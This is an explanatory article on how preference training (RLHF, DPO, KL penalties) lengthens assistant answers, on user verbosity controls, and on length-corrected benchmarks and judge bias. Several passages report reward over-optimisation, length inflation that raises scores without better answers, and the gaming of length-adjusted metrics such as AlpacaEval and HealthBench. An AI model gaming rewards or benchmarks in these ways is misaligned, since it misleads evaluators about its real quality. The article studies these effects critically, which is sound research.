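# Response length, informativeness and quality in AI assistants, and controls that let users adjust them

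## How preference training shapes an assistant's answers

An AI assistant is a language model trained to answer requests in conversation. Most requests have many acceptable answers, some short and some long, and training determines which kind the assistant usually gives. Developers can also leave part of that choice to users. OpenAI's *Introducing GPT‑5 for developers* (2025) announced a "verbosity" setting with the values low, medium and high, and showed GPT‑5's answers to "Why is the sky blue?" at each setting.

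The low answer is a single paragraph of about 90 words. It explains that air molecules scatter short wavelengths of light far more than long ones, so blue light reaches the eye from every part of the sky, and it ends with one sentence on violet and one on red sunsets. The medium answer is about 95 words. It puts some of the explanation into bullet points and adds that the strength of scattering is roughly proportional to one over the fourth power of the wavelength. The high answer is about 265 words under several headings, and also covers haze, polarised sunglasses, the skies of Mars and the black daytime sky Earth would have without air.

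No single ranking of the three answers suits everybody. A parent with a six-year-old waiting wants the low answer, or one with even less detail. A physics student wants the fourth-power law, which only the medium answer gives, and a photographer may appreciate the information on polarisation. The longer answers also omit a fact that the low answer includes, which is that air molecules are much smaller than the wavelength of light. Yet the standard way of training assistants gives each answer one score.

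### From predicting text to answering questions

A language model assigns a probability to every possible next token (a word or a fragment of one) and writes by drawing one token after another. Developers first train it to predict enormous amounts of text, mostly from the web. The textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Lambert, 2025) compares how two models continue the words "The president of the united states in 2006 was". Meta's Llama 3.1 405B Base, which has had only this first stage of training, answers George W. Bush and then continues with text about the governor of Florida, an executive order and the Gregorian calendar. Tülu 3 405B, which has had further training, names Bush, gives the dates of his two terms and then stops, which is also a learned behavior.

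That further training starts with supervised fine-tuning. Developers collect prompts with good answers and train the model to reproduce the answers, token by token. This teaches the model the format of question and reply, but because it only provides answers to imitate, it can't show the model that one answer is better than another.

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) adds human comparisons of answers. In OpenAI's 2022 recipe for InstructGPT, which later work took as its template, people compare answers from the fine-tuned model, a second model learns to predict their choices, and the assistant is then trained to give answers that the second model scores highly. Lambert puts the scale at about 10,000 examples for fine-tuning, 33,000 prompts for the comparisons and 31,000 for the last stage. Leading assistants now go through many more rounds of training, in an order that varies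 by developer.

### Turning comparisons into a score

The raw material is the preference pair: two answers to one prompt, with a mark on the one that the labeller liked better. The model that learns from these pairs is the reward model. It is usually a language model with a small extra layer that outputs a single number, and the link between that number and people's choices is a formula from statistics, the Bradley–Terry model:

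$$P(y_1 \succ y_2 \mid x) = \frac{e^{r(x,y_1)}}{e^{r(x,y_1)}+e^{r(x,y_2)}} = \sigma\big(r(x,y_1)-r(x,y_2)\big)$$

Here x is the prompt, y₁ and y₂ are the answers, r is the score, and σ is the logistic function, 1/(1 + e⁻ᶻ), which turns any number z into a probability. The probability depends only on the difference between the two scores. If the scores are equal, each answer has a 50% chance of being preferred. An answer that scores 1 point higher has a 73% chance, and one that scores 2 points higher has an 88% chance. Training adjusts the reward model to minimise −log σ(r(x, chosen) − r(x, rejected)) across all the pairs, which pushes the chosen answer's score above the rejected one's.

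A preference pair records which answer won but not why. If the winner was longer, tidier and more accurate, the reward model may learn to give credit for any of these qualities. Its score also depends only on the prompt and the answer, not on who is reading. Suppose that 60 of 100 labellers firmly prefer a long answer to some question and the other 40 just as firmly prefer a short one. The best-fitting gap between the two answers' scores is log(0.6/0.4), or about 0.41, in favour of the long answer. The scores therefore represent a sharp disagreement as a mild preference that none of the labellers holds. Lambert attributes the tendency of trained assistants to write long answers to this kind of averaging over many labellers.

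### Raising the score while staying close to the original

The assistant in training is called the policy, a probability distribution over answers to a prompt. Training it only to maximise the reward model's score goes wrong because that model approximates human judgement, and does so reliably only on text like the text it was trained on. A policy optimised hard enough finds answers that score well for bad reasons; Lambert mentions the repetition of rare tokens that the reward model overrates. *Transformer-Based Language Models Across Domain Verticals* (2026), a survey, lists this over-optimisation among RLHF's documented failures, along with mode collapse, in which the policy keeps giving the same few answers.

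Developers therefore subtract a penalty from the reward for diverging from the reference model, usually the model after supervised fine-tuning. The penalty is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which measures how much one probability distribution differs from another. Developers estimate it by sampling answers from the policy, the model being trained, and averaging the logarithm of the ratio of each answer's probability under the policy to its probability under the reference model. The divergence is zero when the two distributions are identical.

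Because the penalty is averaged over the policy's own answers, it is larger for giving answers the reference model rarely gives than for narrowing the range of answers. If the reference model gives two answers equally often, a policy that drops one of them incurs a penalty of log 2, about 0.7. A policy that always gives an answer to which the reference model assigned a one-in-a-million chance incurs a penalty of about 13.8.

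With π for the policy and π_ref for the reference model, the full objective is:

$$\max_{\pi}\; \mathbb{E}_{x,\;y\sim\pi}\big[r(x,y)\big] - \beta\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi\,\|\,\pi_{\mathrm{ref}})$$

The number β sets the price of straying. This problem has an exact solution, which Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, took from earlier work and put to new use:

$$\pi^{*}(y\mid x) = \frac{1}{Z(x)}\,\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y\mid x)\,\exp\!\big(r(x,y)/\beta\big)$$

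The objective is to maximize the policy's average of r − β log(π/π_ref). Dividing by −β turns this into minimizing the average of log(π/π_ref) − r/β, which equals the average of log(π/(π_ref·exp(r/β))). Dividing π_ref·exp(r/β) by its sum over all answers, Z(x), makes it a probability distribution. The quantity to minimize is then the KL divergence between the policy and this distribution, minus log Z(x), which the policy cannot affect. A KL divergence reaches its minimum of zero only when the two distributions are identical, so the best policy is π_ref·exp(r/β)/Z(x).

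The ideal policy takes the reference model's probability for each answer and multiplies it by a factor that grows exponentially with its score. An answer that the reference model could never give stays impossible. Two answers with equal scores keep the same probability ratio they had under the reference model.

A large β keeps the policy close to the reference model, and as β shrinks towards zero the policy concentrates all its probability on the top-scoring answer. The labellers who split 60 to 40 in favour of the long answer show how quickly this happens. If the reference model gives only the long answer and the short one, equally often, the ideal policy gives the long answer 60% of the time at β = 1, which matches the labellers, 69% at β = 0.5, and 98% at β = 0.1. At β = 0.1, a modest majority preference has become a near-uniform default, and the policy gives the short answer only 2% of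 the time even though 40% of labellers preferred it.

Real training only approximates this optimum, and the effect of β on length depends on the data. In *A Long Way to Go*, Singhal, Xu and colleagues (2023) trained a 7-billion-parameter Llama model, small and old by present standards, on three preference datasets. On WebGPT, a set of human judgements of long-form answers, the average answer grew from 100 tokens to 230 with β at 0.04, but only to 120 with β at 0.12. The same change in β made almost no difference to length on the other two datasets, which were technical questions from Stack Exchange and synthetic dialogues.

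### Four ways to use the preferences

Developers cannot generate answers directly from the formula for the optimum, because Z(x) is a sum over every possible answer. They use other methods to approach the optimum or get some of its benefit.

Proximal policy optimisation (PPO) is the original choice. The policy generates answers, the reward model scores them, and a second network, the value function, predicts how well they will turn out. PPO makes each token more likely if the outcome is better than predicted and less likely if it is worse, and caps each update to keep training stable. Group relative policy optimisation (GRPO) has no value function. It samples several answers to the same prompt and compares each answer's score with the group's average.

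Rafailov and colleagues introduced direct preference optimisation (DPO), which needs no separate reward model. Solving the formula above for r gives β log(π*/π_ref) + β log Z(x). Substituting this into the Bradley–Terry formula cancels the Z(x) terms, because both answers in a pair share a prompt. The resulting loss trains the policy directly on the pairs. *A Survey of Direct Preference Optimization* (2025) points out that this loss keeps the KL constraint implicitly, through its comparison with the reference model.

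Best-of-n sampling trains nothing. It draws n answers from an existing model and returns the one with the highest reward.

Many developers now remove the KL penalty when they train models to reason through mathematics and code, where a program can check the result and the reward is harder to game. The penalty is still standard when the reward comes from a learned model of human preferences.

### Length, informativeness, quality, diversity and repetitiveness

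Lambert shows how Tülu 3 70B answered the question "What is reinforcement learning from human feedback?" before and after DPO. The earlier answer is four paragraphs of plain prose, under 300 words. The later one is nearly twice as long, with numbered points, bold labels and separate parts on applications and challenges, even though the developers used a version of DPO that controls for length. Lambert judges the information in the two to be similar. This single example illustrates the change but isn't enough to measure it, and describing it requires several terms that people often confuse.

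Length is a count of tokens or words. Models split text into tokens differently, so the same sentence can have different token counts in two models. Informativeness is how much correct, relevant information an answer gives its reader. Length can be a sign of informativeness, and Singhal and colleagues allow that a longer answer may be legitimately better for this reason. Quality is the broadest term and means how good the answer is overall for the person who asked.

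Preference training can reduce diversity, which is how much separate answers to the same prompt differ in content or form. Rafailov and colleagues say that one purpose of the KL penalty is to preserve diversity. Low diversity is different from repetitiveness, which is how often words, phrases or points recur within a single answer or conversation. An assistant that gives every user the same paragraph has low diversity, even if nothing in the paragraph is repeated.

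A question about boiling an egg is enough to distinguish the five. Every answer below has nine words except the one that changes length.

| What changes | Answer to "How long should I boil an egg?" |
|---|---|
| Starting point | Boil it for nine minutes for a firm yolk. |
| Length | To get a firm yolk, leave the egg in the boiling water for nine minutes. |
| Informativeness | Boil it nine minutes for firm, six for soft. |
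| Repetitiveness | Nine minutes gives a firm yolk: boil nine minutes. |
| Quality | It for nine minutes boil, a firm yolk for. |
| Diversity | On a second asking: A firm yolk needs nine minutes in boiling water. |

The separation is imperfect. Readers may disagree about whether the time for a soft yolk makes up for the clipped wording, and a strict reader would also mark the repetitive answer down a little for quality.

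### Visible answers and hidden reasoning

Many current models write out intermediate reasoning before they answer, and products often hide it from the user. A response therefore has two lengths, that of the reasoning and that of the answer. A model can reason for thousands of tokens and then give a one-word answer.

GPT‑5 has separate settings for the length of its visible answer, called verbosity, and for how much it thinks first, called reasoning effort. Explicit instructions override verbosity, so a user who asks for a five-paragraph essay should get five paragraphs at any setting, though the paragraphs may be longer or shorter. Reasoning effort ranged from minimal to high at launch. OpenAI found that raising it above low added little on fairly simple retrieval from long documents but several percentage points on a test of visual reasoning. Some open models, including OpenAI's gpt-oss,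 take a low, medium or high effort level from the system prompt, the standing instructions that precede a conversation.

Reasoning and answers also grow longer for different reasons. Training on checkable problems makes models generate more tokens, and Lambert reports that this growth is strongly associated with better results. Early RLHF lengthened the answers themselves, which brought only marginal gains in preference. A count of generated tokens is a poor guide to how much a user has to read, because it can include reasoning as well as the answer. GPT‑5's limit of 128,000 generated tokens, for example, covers both.

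## Why a change in length usually trades one good for another

Suppose an assistant can answer a question in four ways. Answer A gives only the result, in 100 tokens. B adds the main reason and takes 200 tokens. C also includes a worked example and the main exception, and takes 400. D takes 400 tokens too, but it is roughly B with a preamble, a restatement of the question and a closing summary. Suppose also that their scores for content alone, ignoring reading time, are 1.0 for A, 1.6 for B, 2.0 for C and 1.5 for D. D scores slightly lower than B because the padding gets in the way a little.

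On these numbers D is a mistake for any reader, because B is half as long and scores higher. In optimisation terms, B dominates D. *Traversing Pareto Optimal Policies* (Qiu, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) gives the standard definition, that one option dominates another if it is at least as good on every objective and better on at least one. Nothing dominates A, B or C, so those three make up the quality frontier. The technical literature usually calls this the Pareto front. *Which Preferences to Train On?* (Lee, Cho and Park, 2026) describes it as the trade-offs from which no objective can improve without making another worse.

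Replacing D with B therefore loses nothing. Replacing C with B saves 200 tokens but loses the worked case and the exception, so whether it is an improvement depends on the reader.

### Putting a price on length

The simplest way to model a reader's impatience is to subtract λ points from a response's score for every 100 tokens. Developers build similar penalties into training.

| Answer | Tokens | Score | Net at λ = 0 | Net at λ = 0.3 | Net at λ = 0.7 |
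|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 100 | 1.0 | 1.0 | 0.7 | **0.3** |
| B | 200 | 1.6 | 1.6 | **1.0** | 0.2 |
| C | 400 | 2.0 | **2.0** | 0.8 | −0.8 |
| D | 400 | 1.5 | 1.5 | 0.3 | −1.3 |

C scores highest when λ is below 0.2, B when it is between 0.2 and 0.6, and A when it is above 0.6. D never scores highest because it is half a point below C at every value of λ.

A trained policy does not always give the highest-scoring answer. If β is 0.5 and the reference model gives all four answers equally often, then at the KL optimum each answer's probability is proportional to exp(net score/0.5).

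| Setting | A | B | C | D | Mean tokens | Mean score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| λ = 0 | 7% | 23% | 51% | 19% | 333 | 1.74 |
| λ = 0.3 | 22% | 41% | 27% | 10% | 252 | 1.57 |
| λ = 0, D impossible | 9% | 28% | 63% | – | 318 | 1.80 |

The penalty shortens the average answer by a quarter and lowers the average score by a tenth. It makes C and D rarer by the same factor because they are equally long, so C stays about 2.7 times as likely as D whatever the value of λ. Removing only D shortens the average answer by just 15 tokens but raises the average score.

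A penalty on length treats detail and padding alike, so telling them apart requires another method. For this reason, the rating guide for *HelpSteer3-Preference* (2025), a dataset of human judgements, rates verbosity on a separate scale. It warns raters that an answer can be verbose through repetition or through rich detail.

### Shortening real answers

In *Say Less, Mean Better*, Alyosify, Imbabi and colleagues (2026) produced something close to a real version of the four answers. They put 330 questions to three small open models and shortened the answers in several ways. One was to tell the model to answer in about 200 words. Another was an early stop, which makes the token that ends an answer more likely as the answer grows, either at any point or only where a sentence or block is complete. A separate model scored the answers from 1 to 10.

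| Method | Tokens saved | Score |
|---|---|---|
| No change | 0% | 8.42 |
| Early stop at complete sentences | 19.8% | 8.22 |
| Early stop anywhere | 32.6% | 7.51 |
| 200-word instruction | 45.3% | 8.07 |
| Instruction and early stop at complete sentences | 47.6% | 8.04 |
| Instruction and early stop anywhere | 50.8% | 7.83 |

Stopping anywhere, without the instruction, is the only method in this table that another method beats on both measures. The plain instruction saved more tokens and scored higher, while stopping anywhere left 59% of answers cut off in the middle of something. Among the other five methods, each further saving comes with a lower score.

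The instruction cut nearly half the tokens for a loss of 0.35 points, but the judge also marked 22.0% of those answers as incomplete, up from 14.7%. That rise is uncertain, since the judge reported missing parts more often than human readers did. A fixed target can also make short answers longer. On mathematics, the system that combined the instruction with the guarded early stop increased one model's answer length from 183 tokens to 260.

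### Reaching the frontier and shifting it

A model inside its frontier can improve on one good without giving up another, and even the ideal policy in the toy example is inside its frontier. At λ = 0 it averages 333 tokens and scores 1.74, whereas giving C two-thirds of the time and B the rest would score 1.87 at the same length. The policy falls short because the pull towards the reference model keeps some probability on D and A. Some requests also have a short answer that leaves nothing out. *Do Chatbot LLMs Talk Too Much?* (2026) is a benchmark made entirely of such prompts, where any extra length only makes the response worse.

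Training can make a model's answers much longer than their quality requires. In *Tackling Length Inflation Without Trade-offs*, Li, Lou and colleagues (2026) trained Qwen3-8B, with its reasoning mode off, against a reward model. Ordinary reinforcement learning raised its score on a benchmark of hard chat prompts from 77.2 to 90.6 but doubled its average answer length from 1,171 tokens to 2,343. Their method, GR³, scales down an answer's reward as its length increases relative to other answers sampled for the same prompt. It reached a score of 92.8 with an average of 1,178 tokens, so the model didn't need longer answers to improve its score.

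GR³ scored more than 15 points higher than the starting model while using seven more tokens. Better training improves the available trade-offs between length and quality, but someone who can only prompt or configure a finished model is limited to what that model can do.

GR³ lost quality in a later test, despite the promise of no trade-offs in its paper's title. Weng, Bi and colleagues (2026), in *Quality Determines Direction, Length Shapes Magnitude*, tested it on two other models, counting hidden reasoning in the length. It made responses about a third shorter than training without length control did, but kept only 75.5% and 70.2% of that training's quality gains. Their own method, which rewards brevity only in answers that beat the average quality of their group, kept 102.0% and 98.4% at nearly the same length. The setups differ enough that the two papers do not flatly contradict each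 other. Still, for similar reductions in length, one method lost about 25% to 30% of the gain and the other almost none, so a loss of quality after shortening doesn't prove that the loss was unavoidable.

Shorter answers may sometimes even be more accurate. The best-known figure for this comes from *Brevity Constraints Reverse Performance Hierarchies in Language Models* (Hakim, 2026), in which large models' accuracy rose by 26.3 percentage points when they were told to be brief. But the test used 115 of 1,485 problems, chosen because large models had done worse on them than small ones, and almost any change of prompt might appear to help on problems selected that way. On the questions about a reading passage, brevity did not narrow the gap between large and small models.

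### Two readers and one answer

Of the four answers, a student revising for an exam wants C because they don't mind length at all (λ = 0), while a driver hearing the answer through a car speaker wants A because they mind it a great deal (λ = 0.7).

If the assistant must give both the same answer, A leaves the student 1.0 point worse off than C would, and C leaves the driver 1.1 points worse off than A would. B is the best compromise, because the student loses 0.4 points and the driver 0.1, for a total of 0.5. But neither of them likes B best. It suits a reader with a λ of 0.35, halfway between theirs. With a control that gives the student C and the driver A, neither loses any points.

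This is the basic case for letting users adjust an assistant, and better training does not weaken it. If every score in the example rose by half a point, B would still leave the two readers a total of 0.5 points short of their favourites. The case assumes that people know which setting they want and bother to choose it, and that the model follows the setting without getting worse. Adding the two readers' losses together also assumes that a point lost by the student matters as much as a point lost by the driver.

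People do disagree about how long an answer should be. In *Diverging Preferences*, Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2024) examined the individual judgements behind two preference datasets and found real disagreement over which answer was better in 39% of the pairs in one and 24% in the other. They then read samples of these disagreements and found that verbosity was a cause, sometimes one of several, in 38% of those from the first dataset and 44% from the second. In one pair, the two answers to whether a gold or a silver necklace makes a better gift were 356 and 53 words long. The labellers were judging answers to other people's requests, so the figures are only a rough guide to how much actual users differ.

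The value of λ depends on the situation as much as on the person, and it may change if the student is driving an hour later. *Following Length Constraints in Instructions* (2024) uses the example request "Give me information about Coco Gauff", which a few sentences, a few paragraphs or several pages could all satisfy. The right length often depends on where the answer will appear, such as on a phone, on a laptop or in a voice interface.

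### Thoroughness and diversity

The same reasoning applies to thoroughness. An answer that includes an irrelevant warning and omits a relevant one is worse than it could be. But choosing between explaining three cases and giving eight cases a line each, in the same space, trades depth for coverage, and a beginner and an expert may well choose differently.

Diversity, a property of a model's answers taken together, can also trade against quality. Wang, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Optimizing Diversity and Quality through Base-Aligned Model Collaboration*, sampled ten answers per prompt from Llama-3-8B before and after its training as an assistant. Before that training, the ten answers fell into 8.13 groups of distinct meaning on average, with a mean reward of 1.28. Afterward, they fell into 2.58 groups, with a mean reward of 7.62. Neither model was better on both measures. Someone collecting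 ideas for a story can use more varied answers than someone who wants one good holiday suggestion, and Wang and colleagues conclude that no fixed design can resolve this trade-off.

Training can move this frontier too. In *Jointly Reinforcing Diversity and Quality in Language Model Generations*, Li, Zhang and colleagues (2025) applied ordinary reinforcement learning to Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. Its win rate on a standard chat benchmark rose from 31.9% to 48.7%, but its distinct answers per prompt fell from 5.28 to 2.08. Multiplying each answer's reward by how much the answer differed from the others brought the win rate to 55.2% and the distinct answers to 5.49. Changing the temperature, the setting for how randomly a model samples its tokens, moved each trained model along its own trade-off curve, and the model trained with the new reward had a better curve.

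All of these comparisons depend on which qualities are measured. Wang and colleagues checked eleven measures of diversity against two of quality because they considered no single measure complete. Each added quality also makes it harder for one option to dominate another, since it must match the other on that quality too. Even D could return to the frontier if friendliness counted and some readers liked the preamble. Saying that a cut loses nothing therefore means only that it loses nothing on the qualities measured.

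### Points that fixed weights miss

Subtracting λ per 100 tokens is an example of linear weighting, which adds up the qualities with a fixed weight on each. Linear weighting can exclude an answer whatever the weights, even if no other answer dominates it. Suppose we add an answer E, with 300 tokens and a score of 1.75. Nothing dominates E, since B is shorter but worse and C is better but longer. But E beats B only when λ is below 0.15 and beats C only when λ is above 0.25, so no value of λ selects E.

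On a graph of score against length, E lies just below the straight line from B to C, in a dent that makes the frontier non-convex. *ParetoHqD* (2025) describes the extreme case, a frontier that curves inward along its whole length, where any fixed weighting of the two goals selects one of the endpoints. The measurements by Alyosify and colleagues may contain a small dent. Stopping early at complete sentences saved 19.8% of tokens at a score of 8.22, while the straight line from no change to the 200-word instruction passes through about 8.27 at that saving. No fixed penalty per token would make the early stop the best choice, although a gap that small could be noise.

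Randomising partly solves this problem. Tossing a coin between B and C gives 300 tokens and 1.8 points on average, which beats E. Qiu and colleagues prove that linear weights can reach every point on the frontier if the policy may randomise in this way, but can miss some if it must always make the same choice. Randomising is enough for a developer who cares about averages, but it works less well for a reader with room for 300 tokens, because half the time the answer will be 400 tokens long. Weights also give poor control along the straight line between B and C. At λ = 0.2, B, C and every mixture of them tie, so the weight does not determine which mixture the policy ends up with.

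Other rules can pick E directly. The simplest is to set a hard limit and choose the best answer of at most 300 tokens. *Reward-free Alignment for Conflicting Objectives* (2026) lists this approach, called the ε-constraint method, among the standard remedies for non-convex frontiers. Qiu and colleagues favour Tchebycheff scalarisation, which measures how far each answer falls short of the best available on each quality, weights these shortfalls, and chooses the answer whose largest weighted shortfall is smallest. If one point of score counts as much as 600 tokens, E's largest shortfall is the 200 tokens by which it exceeds A. B's is equivalent to 240 tokens, C's to 300 and A's to 600, so this method chooses E.

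## Measuring quality separately from length

A frontier of quality against length is only as reliable as the quality score, and some automatic scores rise with length almost regardless of what the extra words contain. In *Length-Controlled AlpacaEval*, Dubois, Galambosi and colleagues (2024) tested one such score by having GPT-4 Turbo answer 805 requests three times: once normally, once told to be as concise as possible while still including all the necessary information, and once told to give as much detail as possible. An AI judge, also based on GPT-4 Turbo, compared the concise and detailed answers with the normal ones. The detailed answers had a win rate of 64.3% and the concise ones 22.9%, although the same model wrote both.

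### Estimating the result at equal length

Those win rates come from AlpacaEval, a cheap substitute for human evaluation. Its score for a model is the average probability that the judge prefers the model's answer to a baseline model's answer. Dubois and colleagues wanted to know what the score would be if the two answers were equally long. They fitted a logistic regression to the judge's verdicts, with m for the model, b for the baseline and x for the request:

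$$P(m \text{ beats } b \mid x) = \sigma\big(\underbrace{\theta_m - \theta_b}_{\text{model}} + \underbrace{\phi\,\tanh(\Delta/s)}_{\text{length}} + \underbrace{(\psi_m-\psi_b)\,\gamma_x}_{\text{request}}\big)$$

The model term is the model's general strength relative to the baseline. In the length term, Δ is the difference in length between the two answers, s is the standard deviation of that difference, and φ is how strongly length affects the verdict. The tanh function levels off at 1, so an answer that is already much longer gains little from being longer still. The request term accounts for some requests being harder for the baseline than others. After fitting the regression, Dubois and colleagues remove the length term and average the resulting probabilities over all requests.

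Suppose the model and request terms sum to zero, φ is 0.6, and the model's answers are one standard deviation longer than the baseline's. The length term is then 0.6 × tanh(1), or about 0.46, which gives a raw win rate of 61%. Removing the length term lowers the win rate to 50%.

For GPT-4 Turbo's three sets of answers, the correction narrowed the range from 22.9–64.3% to 41.9–51.6%. On the leaderboard, an older GPT-4 whose answers averaged 1,140 characters rose 20 places, while three preference-trained open models with answers about twice as long each fell eight. Across 38 models, the leaderboard's rank correlation with Chatbot Arena, where people put a question to two anonymous models and vote for the better answer, rose from 0.94 to 0.98. The evidence for that improvement is only suggestive (p = 0.07), and the Arena's voters may also prefer longer answers.

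Dubois and colleagues also tried to game their own metric. They truncated most of a GPT-4 model's answers to a few characters, leaving intact only those that were much better than the baseline's and about as long. The regression then attributed the short answers' losses to their length, and the win rate rose from 3.7% to 25.9%. A mild penalty on large values of φ reduced it to 12.2% and barely changed the scores of models whose answers had not been manipulated.

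The method attributes to length anything that changes along with length, a limitation no such penalty can fix. GPT-4 Turbo's concise answers still lose after the correction, with a win rate of 41.9%. This could be leftover bias, or the concise answers may have omitted something, and the regression can't distinguish the two.

### Length-adjusted HealthBench

HealthBench, OpenAI's test of 5,000 health conversations, now uses a simpler correction. A grading model checks each reply against a rubric of criteria worth points, so a longer reply has more chances to meet one. OpenAI explains in its *GPT-5.5 System Card* (2026) that it ran several of its own models at different verbosity settings and derived a penalty linear in the length of the final answer. Artificial Analysis, an independent testing firm, also reports length-adjusted scores, according to its *Intelligence Benchmarking Methodology*.

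Changing the setting within a model matters because different models differ in ability as well as length. *An evidence-traceable benchmark of clinical reasoning in large language models* (2026) gives more detail of a procedure modelled on OpenAI's. Its researchers computed a mean score and a mean length for each model under each verbosity condition, then found the slope by least squares. Their neutral length was the median of ten models' default answers, which came to 1,151 characters for one type of case. OpenAI's neutral length is 2,000 characters. On the main HealthBench, each further 500 characters costs 2.99 points out of 100, and shorter answers gain at the same rate:

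$$\text{adjusted score} = \text{raw score} - 2.99 \times \frac{\text{characters} - 2000}{500}$$

OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) provides the numbers for a worked example. GPT-5.6 Terra scored 58.7 with replies that averaged 2,285 characters. It loses 1.7 points for being 285 characters over the 2,000-character baseline, which leaves 57.0. GPT-6 Astra scored 56.9 with replies that averaged 1,760 characters. It gains 1.4 points for being 240 characters under the baseline, which brings it to 58.3.

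| Model | Mean characters | Raw score | Adjusted score |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Terra | 2,285 | **58.7** | 57.0 |
| GPT-5.5 | 2,313 | 58.4 | 56.5 |
| GPT-6 Astra | 1,760 | 56.9 | **58.3** |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 1,764 | 55.6 | 57.0 |
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 1,930 | 55.4 | 55.8 |

Astra moves from third place to first, and GPT-5.5 from second to fourth. This order depends on the size of the penalty. Terra leads Astra by 1.8 raw points and writes 525 more characters, so Astra ranks higher only if the penalty is more than about 1.7 points per 500 characters. OpenAI's penalty for HealthBench Professional, a companion test of questions from clinicians, is 1.47, which would have kept Terra ahead.

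On HealthBench Professional, the five models rank in the same order with and without the length adjustment, and Astra is first. OpenAI considers HealthBench Professional a better guide to progress than the older HealthBench, where the best models are approaching a ceiling set by noise. Changes in rank among models two or three points apart therefore deserve little weight. The adjustment can matter more when replies differ greatly in length. Among the five models in the GPT-5.5 card, GPT-5.1 had the highest raw HealthBench score, 64.2, with replies that averaged 4,222 characters, but its adjusted score, 50.9, was the lowest.

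### Testing the judge for length bias

Such corrections adjust a score after the judge has given it. An evaluator can also test the judge directly, on pairs of answers designed so that the better one is known in advance. *Judging the Judges* (Soumik, 2026) did this with two kinds of pair.

In 50 expansion pairs, a model padded a short answer with elaboration but no new facts, from 64 words to 178 on average, so the longer answer is no better. The 25 truncation pairs each contain a full answer, averaging 485 words, and a copy cut to about 40% of its length, so the longer answer is clearly better. The expansion score is the share of verdicts for the longer answer minus the share for the shorter one, so it runs from −1 to +1. The truncation score is the share of pairs in which the judge chose the full answer.

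| Judge | Expansion score | Truncation score |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.3-70B | +0.44 | 0.88 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | +0.40 | 1.00 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | +0.24 | 1.00 |
| GPT-4o | −0.04 | 0.96 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | −0.12 | 1.00 |

Both tests are needed to evaluate a judge. A judge that always picked the longer answer would get a perfect truncation score, but its expansion score of +1.00 would reveal the bias. A judge that chose at random would look unbiased on expansion, with a score of about zero, but would score only about 0.50 on truncation. None of the five judges fits either description. Llama and Gemini 2.5 Pro recognise complete answers but also reward padding. GPT-4o and Claude Sonnet 4 also recognise complete answers but show no sign of favouring padding.

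The samples are small. For a judge that never declares a tie, 50 pairs give a standard error of about 0.14, so the scores of GPT-4o, Claude and even Gemini 2.5 Flash are compatible with no bias. In 16 of the expansion pairs, the intended expansion was shorter than the original. Soumik scored by which answer was actually longer, but the assumption that the longer answer is mostly filler is weaker for those pairs. The judges date from 2024 and 2025, and their differences are a good reason to test whichever model is judging now.

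Better prompting did not remove the bias. Soumik had the judges reason step by step, score the answers against a rubric and see each pair in both orders. On a separate set of 400 comparisons with human verdicts, this raised Claude's agreement with people from 58.0% to 69.5%. But it also made Claude and GPT-4o more partial to padding, raising Claude's expansion score from −0.12 to +0.14 and GPT-4o's from −0.04 to +0.28.

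### Controlling for formatting as well

Four of the five judges had a stronger bias towards formatting than towards length. Soumik showed them the same content as plain prose and as markdown, which adds headings, lists and bold. On the same scale from −1 to +1, the preference for markdown was +0.76 for Gemini 2.5 Pro, +0.72 for Flash, +0.68 for Claude, +0.40 for Llama and +0.10 for GPT-4o. Two human readers, one of them Soumik, chose the markdown version 57% of the time in a sample of 30 pairs. Long answers often have more formatting, so correcting for length alone may leave a good deal of bias.

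Dubois and colleagues note that their regression can include additional features. Chatbot Arena's style control applies that idea to human votes. It adds terms to the Bradley–Terry model for differences between the two answers in length and in use of headings, lists and bold type, and estimates their coefficients together with the models' strengths. With a coefficient of 0.2, for instance, an answer with one more unit of that feature would have a 55% chance of winning an otherwise even contest. The resulting strengths are estimates of how the models would fare if their answers had equal length and formatting.

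### What a length penalty takes away

OpenAI's slope presumably reflects both useful detail and padding, so subtracting it is unfair to an answer whose extra length is all useful.

*MDIA* (2026), which describes a medical system built from several cooperating agents, gives some idea of what the detail is worth. On HealthBench Professional, the system's replies of under 2,000 characters had a mean rubric score of 0.47 out of 1, because they dropped points that the rubric required. Replies of 2,000 to 3,000 characters scored 0.68, and those of 4,000 to 5,000 scored 0.71. At the middle of each band, OpenAI's penalty reduces the last two figures to about 0.67 and 0.64, which reverses their order. But the largest possible bonus for brevity is 0.06, so the shortest replies stay far behind. The penalty therefore discourages the last increment of detail without making it pay to leave out the essentials.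 (The short replies may also have gone to different questions, so length may not explain the whole difference.)

The system's developers then told it to aim for 2,000 to 3,000 characters, and its average reply shrank from 4,383 characters to 2,789. OpenAI says it does not include details of the penalty in its own models' prompts, but a published formula is an obvious target for anyone who wants a system to score well on the test.

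The penalty is less well supported when evaluators apply it to models unlike the ones OpenAI used to estimate it. The *KMed-31B Technical Report* (2026) lists an adjusted score of 25.25 for a medical model on HealthBench Hard, a more difficult version of the test, against 41.21 for GPT-5.6 Sol. The medical model's responses averaged about 4,100 characters and GPT-5.6 Sol's about 1,700. These lengths imply raw scores of roughly 42 and 39, so the adjustment turned the medical model's slight lead into a 16-point deficit.

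The choice of slope can determine whether training appears to have helped. *MeditronFO* (2026) reports that medical fine-tuning raised a 70-billion-parameter model's HealthBench score by 10.0 points and its mean reply from 3,250 characters to 5,061. The researchers adjusted for length using the HealthBench Professional rate of 1.47 points per 500 characters, which reduced the gain to 4.6 points. At OpenAI's rate for the main HealthBench test, 2.99 points per 500 characters, the gain would have become a loss of about 0.8 points. Neither rate comes from this model or from the grader the researchers used, so the size of the improvement is unknown.

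The penalty measures how readily length earns points on each rubric. OpenAI subtracts 3.92 points per 500 characters on HealthBench Hard and 0.20 on another variant, HealthBench Consensus. Readers' impatience would not differ twentyfold between the two, so the penalty does not represent the value of a reader's time, the λ of the four-answer example. On the main test, an extra 500 characters raises the adjusted score if they earn more than 2.99 points, the amount OpenAI's models typically gained from the same space. The adjusted score is therefore a reasonable guard against padding but a poor guide to how long an answer should be.

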